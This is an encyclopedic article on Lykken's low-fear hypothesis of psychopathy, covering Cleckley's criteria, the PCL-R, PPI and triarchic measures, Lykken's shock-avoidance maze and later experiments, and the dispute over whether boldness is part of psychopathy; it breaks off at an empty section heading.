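# Lykken's low-fear hypothesis of psychopathy and the dispute over boldness

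## What psychopathy means and how it is measured

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and reckless, irresponsible conduct, though researchers dispute its exact boundaries. In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken proposed that it develops from an unusually weak capacity for fear, and psychologists have argued over this low-fear hypothesis ever since. They also disagree about whether boldness, a combination of fearlessness, calm under stress and social assurance, is part of psychopathy or a healthy trait separate from it. Measurement matters in both arguments because researchers who use different questionnaires may end up studying different kinds of people.

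In *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014) observed that leading figures in the field cannot agree on what psychopathy is. They found that adult measures of psychopathy all pick up antagonism toward other people and a lack of conscientiousness, but that researchers disagree about traits that can be useful to their owner, such as low anxiety and social dominance. They also reviewed statistical evidence that psychopathy is a matter of degree, with no natural break between psychopaths and everyone else. A "psychopath" in a research paper is therefore someone who scores high on a particular measure.

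### Cleckley's portrait

At the start of the nineteenth century, the French physician Philippe Pinel wrote of "insanity without delirium", by which he meant explosive violence in people who otherwise seemed sane. Early psychiatrists used the word "psychopathic" loosely, and by the 1930s they were applying it to hypochondriacs and addicts as well as swindlers.

Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist at a large psychiatric hospital, tried to narrow the meaning of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). He described fifteen patients who talked sensibly and made a good impression, then wrecked their own lives and often harmed other people. They stole, forged and defrauded for very small gains, despite a high risk of being caught. They also tended to abandon whatever they were succeeding at, whether it was honest or not.

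From these cases Cleckley drew sixteen criteria. Four of them describe apparent good health: superficial charm and good intelligence, freedom from delusions and irrational thinking, absence of nervousness, and the rarity of suicide. Another six concern conduct:

- antisocial behavior without adequate motive
- poor judgment and failure to learn from experience
- unreliability
- outlandish behavior when drunk and sometimes when sober
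- an impersonal and trivial sex life
- failure to follow any life plan

The remaining six concern feeling and honesty:

- untruthfulness and insincerity
- lack of remorse or shame
- poverty of the major emotions
- egocentricity and incapacity for love
- loss of insight
- unresponsiveness in personal relations

Of Cleckley's criteria, the absence of nervousness matters most for the low-fear hypothesis. He thought his patients showed less anxiety than the average person, and most of the fifteen histories support this. Later writers disagree about what he meant by the "mask" as a whole. Cleckley also described a businessman, a scientist, a physician and a psychiatrist who in his view had the same inner disturbance but kept up a working life. He called these incomplete cases.

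Cleckley's patients were seldom cruel. Patrick (2010), in *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy*, notes that Cleckley saw the harm they did as a by-product of their shallow and feckless natures. Other writers of the period worked with criminals and described psychopaths as nastier. William and Joan McCord considered lovelessness and guiltlessness the essence of the disorder. Both accounts include poor self-control, but Cleckley's gives more weight to poise and the McCords' to coldness. Today's instruments differ in much the same way.

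### The PCL-R

Cleckley's criteria had no standard scoring method. The psychologist Robert Hare supplied one in 1980 with the Psychopathy Checklist, which he later revised as the PCL-R. A trained rater interviews a prisoner at length, reads the prison and court files, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, according to how well it describes the prisoner over their lifetime. Totals range from 0 to 40.

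Most of the items fall into two groups, called factors because scores on the items in each tend to rise and fall together. Factor 1 has eight items on personality and emotion, including grandiosity, lying, callousness and lack of remorse. Factor 2 has ten items on an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle, including irresponsibility, a constant need for stimulation and juvenile delinquency. Two items, on promiscuity and on many short marriages, belong to neither factor. Hare later split each factor in two, giving four facets: interpersonal, affective, lifestyle and antisocial.

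The PCL-R is the most thoroughly studied measure of psychopathy, but it is hard to administer. Miller and Lynam (2011) note in *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* that it requires a long interview, extensive training and official files, which seldom exist for people outside institutions. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a 2025 study of a Mexican prison, cites good agreement between raters in research settings but agreement ranging from poor to excellent in everyday prison practice.

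There is no universal cutoff score either, though a total of 30 is the usual one in North America. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, a German study from 2025, included participants with totals of 20 or more, on the grounds that European offenders score lower on average. Someone in the "psychopathic" group of one study could therefore be in the comparison group of another.

The PCL-R has no separate item for the absence of nervousness that Cleckley described. Patrick thinks the PCL-R captures a different kind of person, since high scorers tend to be aggressive, unempathic and persistently violent, and so resemble the McCords' criminals more than Cleckley's patients. Others doubt that the omission leaves a gap. *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* (Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) cites work by Neumann and colleagues in which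 the existing items accounted for lack of fear and anxiety well enough.

### The PPI

Scott Lilienfeld and Brian Andrews published the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, or PPI, in 1996 for use with people who have no criminal record. It is a self-report questionnaire that puts little weight on crime. The 2005 revision has 154 statements, each with four possible answers from "false" to "true". Most of the statements belong to one of eight subscales.

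| Subscale | What a high scorer reports | Higher-order factor |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence (earlier, social potency) | Confidence and sway over other people | Fearless dominance |
| Fearlessness | Little worry about harm, a taste for risk | Fearless dominance |
| Stress immunity | Calm in alarming situations | Fearless dominance |
| Machiavellian egocentricity | A ruthless, self-serving attitude to others | Self-centered impulsivity |
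| Rebellious nonconformity | Disregard for social norms | Self-centered impulsivity |
| Blame externalization | A habit of blaming others for one's problems | Self-centered impulsivity |
| Carefree nonplanfulness | Indifference to planning | Self-centered impulsivity |
| Coldheartedness | Little sympathy, guilt or sentiment | Neither |

The last column comes from a later paper, *Factor Structure of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory* (2003), in which Benning, Patrick and colleagues analyzed how scores on the subscales go together and found two broad factors. Researchers now usually call them fearless dominance and self-centered impulsivity. The two are nearly independent, so a high score on fearless dominance does little to predict whether someone is impulsive or exploits others. Two people can therefore have the same PPI total for different reasons, one because of poise and daring and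 the other because of selfishness and bad planning.

The Coldheartedness subscale belongs to neither factor, and many studies leave it out. Miller and Lynam call this unfortunate, since coldness is close to the center of most descriptions of psychopathy. Gao, Murphy and Kofler (2026), in *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits*, note, however, that the subscale has few items and covers low empathy better than it covers other emotional deficits. Because the subscale is separate from both factors, fearlessness and coldness are largely separate in PPI data, which matters for any claim about fear and concern for others.

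### The triarchic model

In *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) tried to reconcile competing descriptions of psychopathy. They described it in terms of three traits, boldness, meanness and disinhibition, which people can have in different amounts. In 2010, Patrick published a manual for the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, a free questionnaire of 58 statements based on this model.

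Boldness combines social dominance, low anxiety and a liking for adventure. Its 19 statements include "I'm afraid of far fewer things than most people" and "I'm a born leader". Agreeing with "I get scared easily" lowers the score. Only about five of the 19 directly concern fear, danger or the unknown. The others deal with persuasion, optimism, resilience, embarrassment and a good opinion of oneself, so a cheerful, persuasive person can score fairly high without being especially fearless. Boldness is nearly the same as fearless dominance on the PPI. In a sample of 156 male prisoners, the two scores correlated at .77, where 1 would be a perfect match.

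Meanness is the model's name for callousness, lack of attachment and exploitation of others. A typical statement is "I don't care much if what I do hurts others", and people who say they sympathize with others' problems score lower. A couple of the statements are about thrills, such as enjoying a high-speed chase. The meanness score therefore partly reflects fearlessness, which matters when interpreting findings that mean people are unafraid.

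Disinhibition covers poor impulse control and lack of planning. The statements used to measure it range from "I jump into things without thinking" to admissions of theft, fraud and robbery. Because some of these statements describe antisocial conduct, disinhibition scores will necessarily predict such conduct to some extent. Boldness scores do not have this overlap, since none of the boldness statements mentions wrongdoing.

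The three scores overlap only in part. Meanness goes along moderately with disinhibition and slightly with boldness, while boldness and disinhibition are almost unrelated.

### Neighboring diagnoses and types

Antisocial personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis based mostly on a record of rule-breaking and irresponsible conduct, and it is roughly two to three times as common as psychopathy. Patrick interprets its criteria as capturing disinhibition well, meanness less well and boldness hardly at all. Many people with the diagnosis are impulsive offenders who lack the emotional coldness of psychopathy, and some psychopathic people do not receive it because they have no such record.

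The psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman first distinguished primary from secondary psychopathy in the 1940s. Primary psychopaths are callous, manipulative and low in anxiety. Secondary psychopaths behave about as badly but are anxious and troubled, and Karpman attributed their conduct to inner conflict. Lykken meant his theory to explain primary psychopathy, so a study that mixes the two groups could miss a real fear deficit.

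### Fear and anxiety

Fear is a response to a present and specific danger. Hofmann, Schneider and Mokros (2021), in *Fearless but anxious?*, describe it as a brief bodily arousal that goes with fighting, fleeing or freezing. Anxiety is a more diffuse and longer-lasting watchfulness about harm that may never come, and it can arise without an external trigger. A driver feels fear when the brakes fail on a hill, but anxiety when lying awake the night before, wondering about the brakes.

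Researchers often blur fear and anxiety, partly through carelessness and partly because the two states share many features. According to a review on the website of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, some researchers doubt that anyone can tell them apart. The same review suggests that the distinction arose partly because early translators of Freud rendered the German *Angst*, which means fear, as "anxiety".

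The instruments also blur the distinction between fear and anxiety. *Relationships between dimensional factors of psychopathy and schizotypy* defines the PPI's fearlessness subscale as an absence of *anticipatory anxiety* about harm. The boldness scale combines answers about being easily scared with answers about worrying over unfamiliar situations. Hofmann and colleagues found no standard measure of either state in research on psychopathy. Many studies of "anxiety" used questionnaires about general unhappiness and nervous distress. Laboratory work has a similar problem. When a light warns a volunteer that an electric shock will follow in a few seconds, the danger is specific but has not yet arrived, so the volunteer's sweating could reasonably be called fear or anxiety.

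Egocentric and antisocial traits can have opposite relationships with anxiety, so measuring them separately affects the results. Gillespie and colleagues gave 285 students, most of them women, questionnaires on psychopathic traits and on how anxious they generally felt. Anxiety scores were about 2 points lower for each standard deviation increase in egocentric traits (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average), and about 4.4 points higher for each standard deviation increase in antisocial traits. The relationships were also opposite in a second study, of violent offenders.

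Such effects would partly cancel out in a total score. Callous traits had no clear link with general anxiety among the students, but offenders with more of these traits had greater difficulty recognizing fearful faces. The finding about offenders is at most suggestive evidence for Lykken's theory, because failing to see fear in someone else's face is different from failing to feel fear oneself.

### Reading a correlation and a standardized difference

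Most of the evidence about fear and psychopathy is reported as one of two statistics, r or d. A correlation, r, measures how closely two scores go together across people. It runs from −1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which one score falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together). A standardized difference, d, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

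The PCL-R illustrates both. *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, a 2025 study of 811 prisoners, reports an average total of 22.3 and a standard deviation of 7.1. Patrick's manual gives a correlation of .35 between boldness and the PCL-R total in another prison sample. If that sample had the same PCL-R mean and standard deviation, a man one standard deviation above average in boldness would on average score 0.35 × 7.1, or about 2.5 points, above the PCL-R mean, at 24.8. Squaring the correlation gives .12, so differences in boldness account for about 12 percent of the variation in PCL-R totals. A correlation of that size can be detected in a few hundred people, but it predicts any one person's score poorly. It can also vary between samples, and was .20 among 169 offenders in treatment for substance abuse.

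Suppose two groups of prisoners average 20.0 and 23.6 on the PCL-R. Dividing the 3.6-point gap by the standard deviation of 7.1 gives a d of about 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of the higher group score above the lower group's average. The d and r scales differ, so with groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of only about .24.

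## Lykken's claim that psychopathy begins with weak fear

Cleckley had noticed that his patients were seldom nervous and did not learn from experience. Lykken thought the first trait explained the second, because someone who does not dread punishment has little reason to stop doing what leads to it. He tested the idea in his doctoral research at the University of Minnesota, which he finished in 1955 and published in 1957.

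### The 1957 study

Lykken used Cleckley's criteria to identify primary psychopaths among prison inmates. He compared them with neurotic, anxious inmates and with people with no criminal record. The anxious inmates were in prison too, so if they did as well as the people with no criminal record and only the primary psychopaths did badly, imprisonment could hardly be the cause.

Lykken believed that the anxiety questionnaires of the time measured neuroticism, a general tendency to feel distressed, rather than how easily a person takes fright. So he began with a questionnaire that asked people to choose between pairs of disagreeable activities, one frightening and the other merely tedious. An item in this style might pair walking along a high ledge with spending a day copying out addresses. If the activities in each pair are about equally unpleasant, a person who keeps choosing the frightening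 one is presumably less put off by fear than most people.

The questionnaire later became known as the Activity Preference Questionnaire. In *SPR Award, 1998*, a citation for a prize Lykken received from fellow psychophysiologists, Fowles (1998) noted that scores on the questionnaire were more closely related to weak sweating before a shock than those on a popular anxiety scale. But the questionnaire may measure caution as much as fear. Its items helped the psychologist Auke Tellegen develop a broad trait called constraint, which combines avoidance of danger with self-control and respect for tradition. An impulsive person might pick the ledge without being especially fearless.

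Choices on a questionnaire also have no consequences. In *Anxiety and Choice Behavior in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Criminals*, Kahler (1969) had 25 psychopathic and 25 other inmates choose five times between a frightening and a tedious task, knowing that they would have to carry out whatever they chose. The psychopaths did not pick the frightening tasks more often than the others, and the two groups did not differ on Lykken's questionnaire either. Kahler wondered whether he had selected the right men, since he had relied on nominations and prison records. That worry is reasonable, because few of his psychopaths may have been of the primary type. But if only fearless prisoners count as primary psychopaths, the claim that primary psychopaths are fearless is true by definition.

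Lykken's first laboratory test was of fear conditioning, which means learning to fear a neutral signal because something painful has followed it. A buzzer sounded, followed by an electric shock. Most people soon begin to sweat slightly at the buzzer, which electrodes can detect because sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. The psychopaths reacted less than the others in anticipation of the shock, according to Fowles and to Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros (2025) in *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal of fear-evoking stimuli*.

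Blain described the skin data in Lykken's dissertation quite differently in her 1974 thesis, *Avoidance-Learning Deficits in Criminal Offenders*, which raises some doubt about this result. In her account, the psychopaths reacted slightly *more* than normal people, but not to a statistically significant degree, and Lykken himself warned that methodological problems made the data hard to interpret. The doubt concerns this one experiment more than the general finding, since Hare and others later observed weak sweating before a shock many times. In *Deficient fear conditioning and self-reported psychopathy*, López, Poy and colleagues (2013) linked weaker fear learning in students to fearless dominance alone.

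The best-known part of the study is the maze, which Lykken built partly from pinball machine parts. It consisted of four levers and a sequence of 20 choices to learn. At each choice, one lever was correct and moved the person on to the next choice. The other three were wrong, and one of them also gave a strong shock. Everyone went through the same sequence 20 times.

Lykken told people to find the correct levers, but not that they could escape the shocks by being careful about *which* mistakes they made. Blain explained why it helps to hide this second task. People who know they are supposed to avoid the shocks may do so for the satisfaction of succeeding. When nobody has mentioned avoiding shocks, people who avoid them are more likely to do so because they dislike them.

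The maze therefore separately measures how quickly a person learns the correct levers, which depends on the reward of advancing, and how often their mistakes land on the shocked lever. Someone who ignored the shocks would hit that lever on about a third of wrong presses, however quickly they learned the sequence, while someone who had come to fear it would hit it less often.

The psychopaths learned the correct levers as quickly as the law-abiding people and the neurotic inmates did. Those two groups also learned to avoid the incorrect levers that gave shocks, but the psychopaths did not. Lykken (1965), in *Neuropsychology and Psychophysiology in Personality Research*, called their avoidance learning "negligible". Psychologists call this kind of learning passive avoidance, which means learning to hold back from an action because punishment has followed it.

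This separation rules out low intelligence, boredom and lack of cooperation as explanations, because any of these should also have slowed the psychopaths in learning the correct levers. They responded normally to reward and poorly to punishment, as Lykken's theory predicts. Cleckley's patients behaved in much the same way.

The maze results cannot show why the shocks failed to deter the psychopaths. They may have felt little fear, minded the pain less than other people did, or been so intent on finding the right lever that they never noticed a pattern among the wrong ones.

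### From weak fear to a psychopathic adult

Poor avoidance of shocks in grown prisoners is a long way from an explanation of how they became psychopaths. To get there, Lykken needed an argument about childhood. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Children must learn not to do many things they would enjoy, and parents teach much of this by punishing them.
2. Punishment works through fear. After a few punishments, the forbidden act (or even the thought of it) makes the child uneasy, and holding back brings relief.
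3. Some children are born much less fearful than others.
4. A child with little fear feels little of this unease, so the same punishments teach the child less.
5. Most parents use methods that work for most children. With a fearless child these methods fail, and the child grows up without the usual restraints.

The idea that punishment works through fear and relief draws heavily on the work of the learning theorist O. Hobart Mowrer. *Autonomic Responsivity During Passive Avoidance in Incarcerated Psychopaths* (Arnett, Howland and colleagues, 1993) lists his theory among those researchers used to connect weak fear conditioning with poor avoidance. Mowrer distinguished two stages of learning. A person first comes to fear a signal, then learns whatever behavior stops the fear. If the fear never develops, holding back brings no relief and so goes unrewarded.

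Lykken's argument is attractive partly because it does not require psychopaths to have especially wicked desires. In his view, they want money, sex, excitement and their own way, as many other people do, but have less fear to stop them.

Even if all the experiments had come out perfectly, they would support only part of this argument, because the prisoners were already adults when Lykken tested them. They may always have been hard to frighten, but a childhood of harsh or erratic punishment might also leave a person indifferent to it. Fowles credits Lykken with later showing, through research with twins, that genes substantially influence several of the bodily reactions psychologists use to study emotion. That makes inborn differences in fearfulness more plausible, although a bodily reaction in a laboratory is not the same as a fearful temperament.

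The claim that children learn restraint mainly through fear is more open to objection. Children also learn from affection and praise, and Lykken himself thought that parents could bring up a fearless child well by appealing to pride. It is also unclear how fear of punishment would produce sympathy, so the argument explains recklessness more easily than coldness. Fear might stop a boy from hitting his sister without making him feel sorry for her.

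### The 1995 version: heroes and psychopaths

Lykken spent most of his career on other subjects, including lie detection, but he returned to psychopathy in his book *The Antisocial Personalities* (1995). He wrote that psychopaths have a "below average endowment of innate fearfulness" (quoted by Schneider and colleagues), and he treated fearlessness as the trait from which the rest of the psychopathic personality grows. He also spoke of a low "fear IQ", which implies that everyone has some capacity for fear and that psychopaths are at the low end of a continuous range.

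In the book, Lykken also distinguished psychopaths from sociopaths, his term for people whose criminality came from their surroundings, especially incompetent parenting. So he did not intend the low-fear hypothesis to explain crime in general. In his account, a child of ordinary temperament could turn out badly if the parents were bad enough, and a fearless child could be too difficult for parents who would have managed well with any other child.

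So a fearless child who does get the right upbringing should turn out well, perhaps remarkably well. According to *antisocial personality*, a page from an online psychology textbook, Lykken suggested in 1982 that astronauts, mountain climbers and world leaders might come from the same biological type as antisocial personalities. He later described the hero and the psychopath as twigs from the same branch.

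One of Lykken's examples was the Victorian explorer Richard Burton. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes Burton as a man of many talents who published several books and was knighted. After narrowly escaping an enemy's attack, he wrote that he was flattered by how many people had been sent to kill him. He was also rumored to have killed a boy who might have seen through one of his disguises. A famous explorer is bound to be unusually brave, however, and Burton's life cannot show how fearless children usually turn out.

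Better evidence would come from people who began with the same temperament and ended up differently. According to *antisocial personality*, Lykken and his colleagues came across several pairs of identical twins in which only one twin was diagnosed with antisocial personality. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, so something else must have caused the difference. But there were few such pairs, and the cause may not have been the parents.

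Adding upbringing to the theory makes it more believable but harder to test. If fearlessness can lead to either heroism or crime, neither outcome counts against the theory. A proper test would have to measure children's fearfulness early in life, record how their parents behaved, and then see how the children turned out. Lykken had no such data on parenting and admitted he was speculating. His claim about heroes also foreshadows the later dispute over boldness, because a trait can cause a disorder without being a symptom of it.

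### The adrenaline experiment

In 1964 the social psychologists Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané repeated the maze experiment with prisoners. They chose the psychopaths partly by Cleckley's criteria and partly by scores on Lykken's questionnaire. As before, the psychopaths learned the correct levers but failed to avoid the shocks. After an injection of adrenaline, they avoided the shocks much better.

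Lykken took this to mean that psychopaths feel little fear because their bodies are not aroused enough. Adrenaline supplied the missing arousal, and for a short time they behaved like anyone else. This interpretation fits a later experiment, in which Chesno and Kilmann (1975) found that primary psychopaths were better at avoiding shocks when loud noise was playing in the background.

Schachter and Latané also tried the reverse, giving some college women chlorpromazine, a tranquilizer that dampens bodily arousal, before they marked their own quiz. Nearly 40 percent of these women cheated, compared with about 20 percent in the ordinary condition. This is one of the few early experiments to connect arousal with something like real misconduct. But a tranquilizer dulls more than fear, so it is hard to say that the women who cheated were less afraid.

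The heart-rate readings did not fit the idea that psychopaths are under-aroused, which predicts slow heartbeats. Schachter and Latané's psychopaths started with faster heartbeats than the other prisoners, and adrenaline raised their rates further. Students with low scores on Lykken's questionnaire also had faster heartbeats after an exam than students with high scores.

Schachter and Latané suggested that some psychopaths are aroused by almost everything. If your heart pounds all day, you can't use it to recognize danger, and only an unusually strong jolt, such as an injection of adrenaline, would feel like fear. Lykken preferred a different explanation. Some physiologists believed that a racing heart reduces the brain's sensitivity to outside events, so perhaps these men were unusually good at shutting out unpleasant ones. He concluded that heart rate alone is not a safe measure of emotion.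 The two explanations differ on whether psychopaths have too little bodily arousal or too much, and the adrenaline result is compatible with either. The evidence was also thin. Blain noted that Schachter and Latané had made continuous heart recordings of only eight people.

Other experimenters did not always find the deficit. Schoenherr, also in 1964, changed the maze so that people could escape a shock only by giving up a response that had previously been correct. Psychopaths then did no worse than normal people. Because the change created a conflict for everyone, this is not quite a failed replication. But when he let the psychopaths choose which maze to work on, they did not avoid the one in which they had received shocks.

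In her own study, Blain started with prisoners who failed to avoid shocks but improved with adrenaline, and tested whether they were psychopaths. They showed no more signs of psychopathy than the prisoners who had learned to avoid the shocks. She also cites earlier work suggesting that as many as half of ordinary volunteers may fail to learn some avoidance tasks. So poor avoidance may be more common among psychopaths, but it is a bad way to identify them.

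### Shock, disapproval and money

In 1970, Frank Schmauk tested whether the kind of punishment matters. He ran a version of Lykken's maze in which pressing one of the wrong levers led to a shock, the experimenter saying "wrong", or the loss of some money. Each person faced only one of these punishments. Schmauk also measured how much people sweated just before they pressed a lever.

The primary psychopaths were worse than normal people at avoiding the shocks and the experimenter's disapproval, and they sweated less beforehand. When money was at stake, they avoided the punished lever about as well as the others and sweated about as much.

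If this result is right, psychopaths can learn from at least some punishments. When they stand to lose money, they can notice which action is costly, remember it and hold back. This is consistent with Lykken's theory, which is specifically about fear, because losing a few coins is annoying rather than frightening. If psychopaths had done badly with every punishment, a general learning problem would have explained this better than weak fear.

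But a simpler reading is that the psychopaths cared about money and did not much care about shocks or the experimenter's opinion of them. Their capacity to dread a punishment would then be normal, but they would differ from other people in which punishments they dreaded. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how much each group minded each punishment. The result also casts doubt on the claim that ordinary parenting must fail with a fearless child, since a boy who shrugs off a scolding might still care a great deal about losing his pocket money.

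Schmauk's experiment had serious weaknesses. Arnett and colleagues pointed out that he had identified psychopaths by a questionnaire scale of doubtful value among offenders, and that his comparison group was not in prison. The second flaw is a particular problem for the money condition because prisoners have few ways to earn. Losing a few coins may have mattered more to them than to people outside, which could have hidden a real deficit.

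Later results with money were mixed. The prisoners in Blain's study who failed to avoid shocks also failed to avoid losing money, and adrenaline again helped them. They did learn to avoid mistakes for which another person was punished. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), Joseph Newman and David Kosson gave 60 prisoners a task with money at stake. The men saw a series of numbers and had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. Psychopaths made more of the punished responses than nonpsychopaths when they could both win and lose money, but not when they could only lose it.

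Newman concluded that the deciding factor was the chance of a reward. In his view, psychopaths are as sensitive to punishment as anyone else, but they do not pause to take it in while they are pursuing a goal. That could explain Lykken's maze results without a lack of fear, since everyone was looking for the correct lever. It explains Schmauk's result less well, because the psychopaths in his study were also looking for the correct lever and still avoided losing money.

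The certainty of punishment also seems to matter. In 1978 Siegel let offenders turn over cards from ten decks, winning chips for some cards and losing them for others. Primary psychopaths kept playing too long when the chance of losing was between 40 and 70 percent, but they stopped as readily as other people when they were sure to lose. Most punishment in real life is uncertain, since children and criminals often get away with things.

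### Fowles and the behavioral inhibition system

In 1980 the psychologist Don Fowles restated the low-fear hypothesis using Jeffrey Gray's theory that separate brain systems respond to reward and to punishment. The behavioral activation system prompts a person to pursue a reward or act to prevent harm. The behavioral inhibition system makes a person stop when there are signs that an action will bring punishment or that an expected reward will not arrive. Fowles argued that psychopaths have a weak inhibition system but respond normally to reward.

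This account fits the maze results well. The psychopath learns the correct levers because his activation system works, but his inhibition system is too weak to stop him from pressing the lever that gives a shock.

To explain the racing heart, Fowles also proposed that heart rate reflects the activation system and sweating reflects the inhibition system. A psychopath waiting for a shock might then have a fast heartbeat and dry palms, because he is ready to act but not anxious. Arnett and colleagues summarized earlier experiments that had found this combination, with psychopaths sweating less than other people at a signal of punishment while their hearts sped up as much or more.

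However, the restatement shifted Lykken's claim from fear to anxiety, which Gray attributed to the inhibition system. In the revised version of Gray's theory, as Schneider and colleagues describe it, a different system handles immediate fear. Someone with a weak inhibition system would therefore not be held back from pressing a risky lever, but might still be terrified by a charging bull. Lykken's experiments all concerned shocks still to come, so their results fit a shortage of anxiety at least as well as a shortage of fear.

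Schmauk's result with money is also harder for Fowles to explain than for Lykken. Lykken could say that losing money is not frightening. But the inhibition system is supposed to respond to signs of punishment in general, so if it is weak in psychopaths, they should be bad at avoiding monetary losses too.

Arnett and colleagues tested this with 63 prisoners, 31 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The prisoners learned by trial and error to press a button for some numbers and not for others, winning or losing ten cents with each press. The researchers, who included Newman, shared his view and expected psychopaths to sweat as much as the others after a loss and to have faster heartbeats. Instead, the psychopaths sweated less often and had slower heartbeats. The differences were small and only marginally significant, but they are somewhat more convincing because they went against the researchers'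 predictions.

Fowles had predicted the weaker sweating. The psychopaths' bodies seemed to react less to losing, but the psychopaths learned to avoid the losing numbers as well as everyone else did. The slow pace of the task may be the reason. A gap of 8 to 14 seconds followed each response, and Newman's group had already found that a forced pause of five seconds was enough to stop psychopaths from responding impulsively. People who react weakly to punishment may still learn from it if something makes them stop and think.

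## The case for boldness as part of psychopathy

Lykken thought the same fearless temperament could produce a hero or a psychopath. That leaves open whether fearlessness is part of psychopathy or only a trait that some psychopaths share with heroes. Lilienfeld, Patrick, Benning and colleagues argued in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* (2012) that it is part of psychopathy. They were answering Miller and Lynam, who had pooled the results of many studies and found that fearless dominance was linked to good adjustment and hardly at all to antisocial conduct.

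Lilienfeld and Patrick accept that boldness often benefits the person who has it. They see no reason to exclude it from psychopathy, because clinicians have described calm, charming psychopaths for about a century, and these traits help explain how such people do so much damage. They add that excluding healthy traits from the start is close to circular reasoning.

### The clinical descriptions

Cleckley wrote that there is "nothing at all odd or queer" about the typical psychopath, who "looks like the real thing". To Cleckley, such people often seemed less awkward than successful people and had fewer small peculiarities. He thought a psychiatrist who examined a typical psychopath directly would find nothing wrong.

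Writers with different ideas about psychopathy reported something similar. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described a glib, charismatic "morbid liar and swindler" and a well-mannered professional criminal who planned ahead. Karpman considered his most predatory patients unmanageable, but found that they could adapt remarkably well when it served some immediate purpose. The McCords called the psychopath "almost the antithesis of neurosis". Even Hare has described psychopaths as witty and likable, though sometimes a little too smooth.

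A pleasant appearance makes psychopaths more dangerous, because people will lend money to, hire or marry a man who seems relaxed and sure of himself, whereas visible hostility and erratic behavior would give them some warning. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues use this point against their opponents, arguing that if psychopaths were merely mean and impulsive, they would make hopeless con artists, and it would be hard to understand why so many people find them appealing.

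The argument from clinical tradition is a good one for con artists, but it doesn't cover the many people with high PCL-R scores who have never conned anyone and are in prison for assault or robbery. People can also learn charm, so it need not come from a lack of fear. And clinicians may best remember the patients who fooled them. Lilienfeld and Patrick treat the clinical tradition as only suggestive and turn to research to test it.

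### Real composure or a false front

Cleckley called the psychopath's normal appearance a mask, which can mean two things. The person may be acting calm while inwardly troubled. Or the calm may be real, and it misleads other people because they assume that someone so steady must also be honest and reliable.

Patrick suggested in 2006 that fearless dominance measures at least part of Cleckley's mask. Miller and Lynam objected that Cleckley believed there was a severe disturbance behind the mask, whereas high scorers on fearless dominance show no sign of one. Lilienfeld and Patrick think Miller and Lynam are expecting one part of the PPI to measure what the whole inventory measures. They take the mask to be low anxiety, charm, poise and apparently sound intelligence in someone who is also reckless and dishonest, so the recklessness and dishonesty should show up on the other PPI scales.

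Some evidence suggests that the composure is real. People who score high on fearless dominance are less prone than others to depression and suicide, according to studies that Lilienfeld and Watts (2016) cite in *Fearless Dominance*. If their composure hid misery, they should be at least as prone to both. The lower rates of depression are not conclusive, because a person who puts on a front for other people might do the same on a questionnaire. The difference in suicide attempts is harder to explain this way. Cleckley's criteria about nervousness and suicide also suggest that he did not think his patients were secretly in torment.

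But if the composure is real, most bold people are not wearing a mask, because they have nothing to hide. Boldness misleads others only when a person also has less visible faults, so the case for including it in psychopathy depends on how it combines with other traits.

### Psychopathy as a combination

In the triarchic model, psychopathy is a combination of traits. Boldness contributes to it when it occurs with meanness, disinhibition or both. Someone high only in boldness or only in disinhibition is not a psychopath.

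Suppose two people lie freely and care little about whom they hurt. When questioned, one blushes and stumbles over the details, while the other stays relaxed and friendly. The relaxed one will probably get away with more. In an honest person, the same manner would do no harm and might be a considerable asset. On this view, we should not expect boldness by itself to predict crime.

Lilienfeld and Patrick defend the idea with an analogy to hypomania, a milder form of mania in which a person is unusually elated, energetic and sure of success. In 2008, Mansell and colleagues published a questionnaire about hypomanic thinking that included a group of items about confidence and overcoming fear, such as "When I feel excited, my fears and worries are no longer real". Among students, scores on these items correlated .26 with hypomanic symptoms. They also correlated .29 with well-being, .30 with energy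 and −.15 with depression.

Lilienfeld and Patrick then imagine a second team who conclude that these items do not belong in a measure of hypomania, because hypomania is an illness and the items are associated with feeling well. Anyone familiar with hypomania would reject this, since confidence and high spirits are typical of the condition. Lilienfeld and Patrick think Miller and Lynam reason the same way about boldness.

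The analogy with hypomania shows that a disorder can include something agreeable, but it is weaker evidence about psychopathy in particular. In hypomania, the good mood itself causes some of the harm, for instance when a person feels so sure of success that he spends his savings. Boldness is supposed to cause harm mainly through other traits, so those who consider it part of psychopathy need to show that it makes those traits worse or changes their effects.

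One way to test this is to look for a statistical interaction, in which the effect of one trait depends on the level of another. If boldness is harmless in careful people but dangerous in impulsive ones, fearless dominance should predict bad outcomes only, or mostly, among people who also score high on self-centered impulsivity. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues conceded that the published tests had not found such interactions for psychiatric diagnoses, personality or bodily reactions. Four years later, Lilienfeld and Watts described the evidence as mixed.

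Failure to find interactions does not refute the triarchic model, because interactions are hard to detect in small samples and the researchers may have looked at the wrong outcomes. Boldness could also affect the kind of misconduct someone commits, such as fraud rather than fighting, without affecting the amount. But if the traits simply add up, the word "configuration" implies more than the data support. The case for including boldness would then depend on its own relation to psychopathic behavior, which is weak.

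### From low threat sensitivity to boldness and meanness

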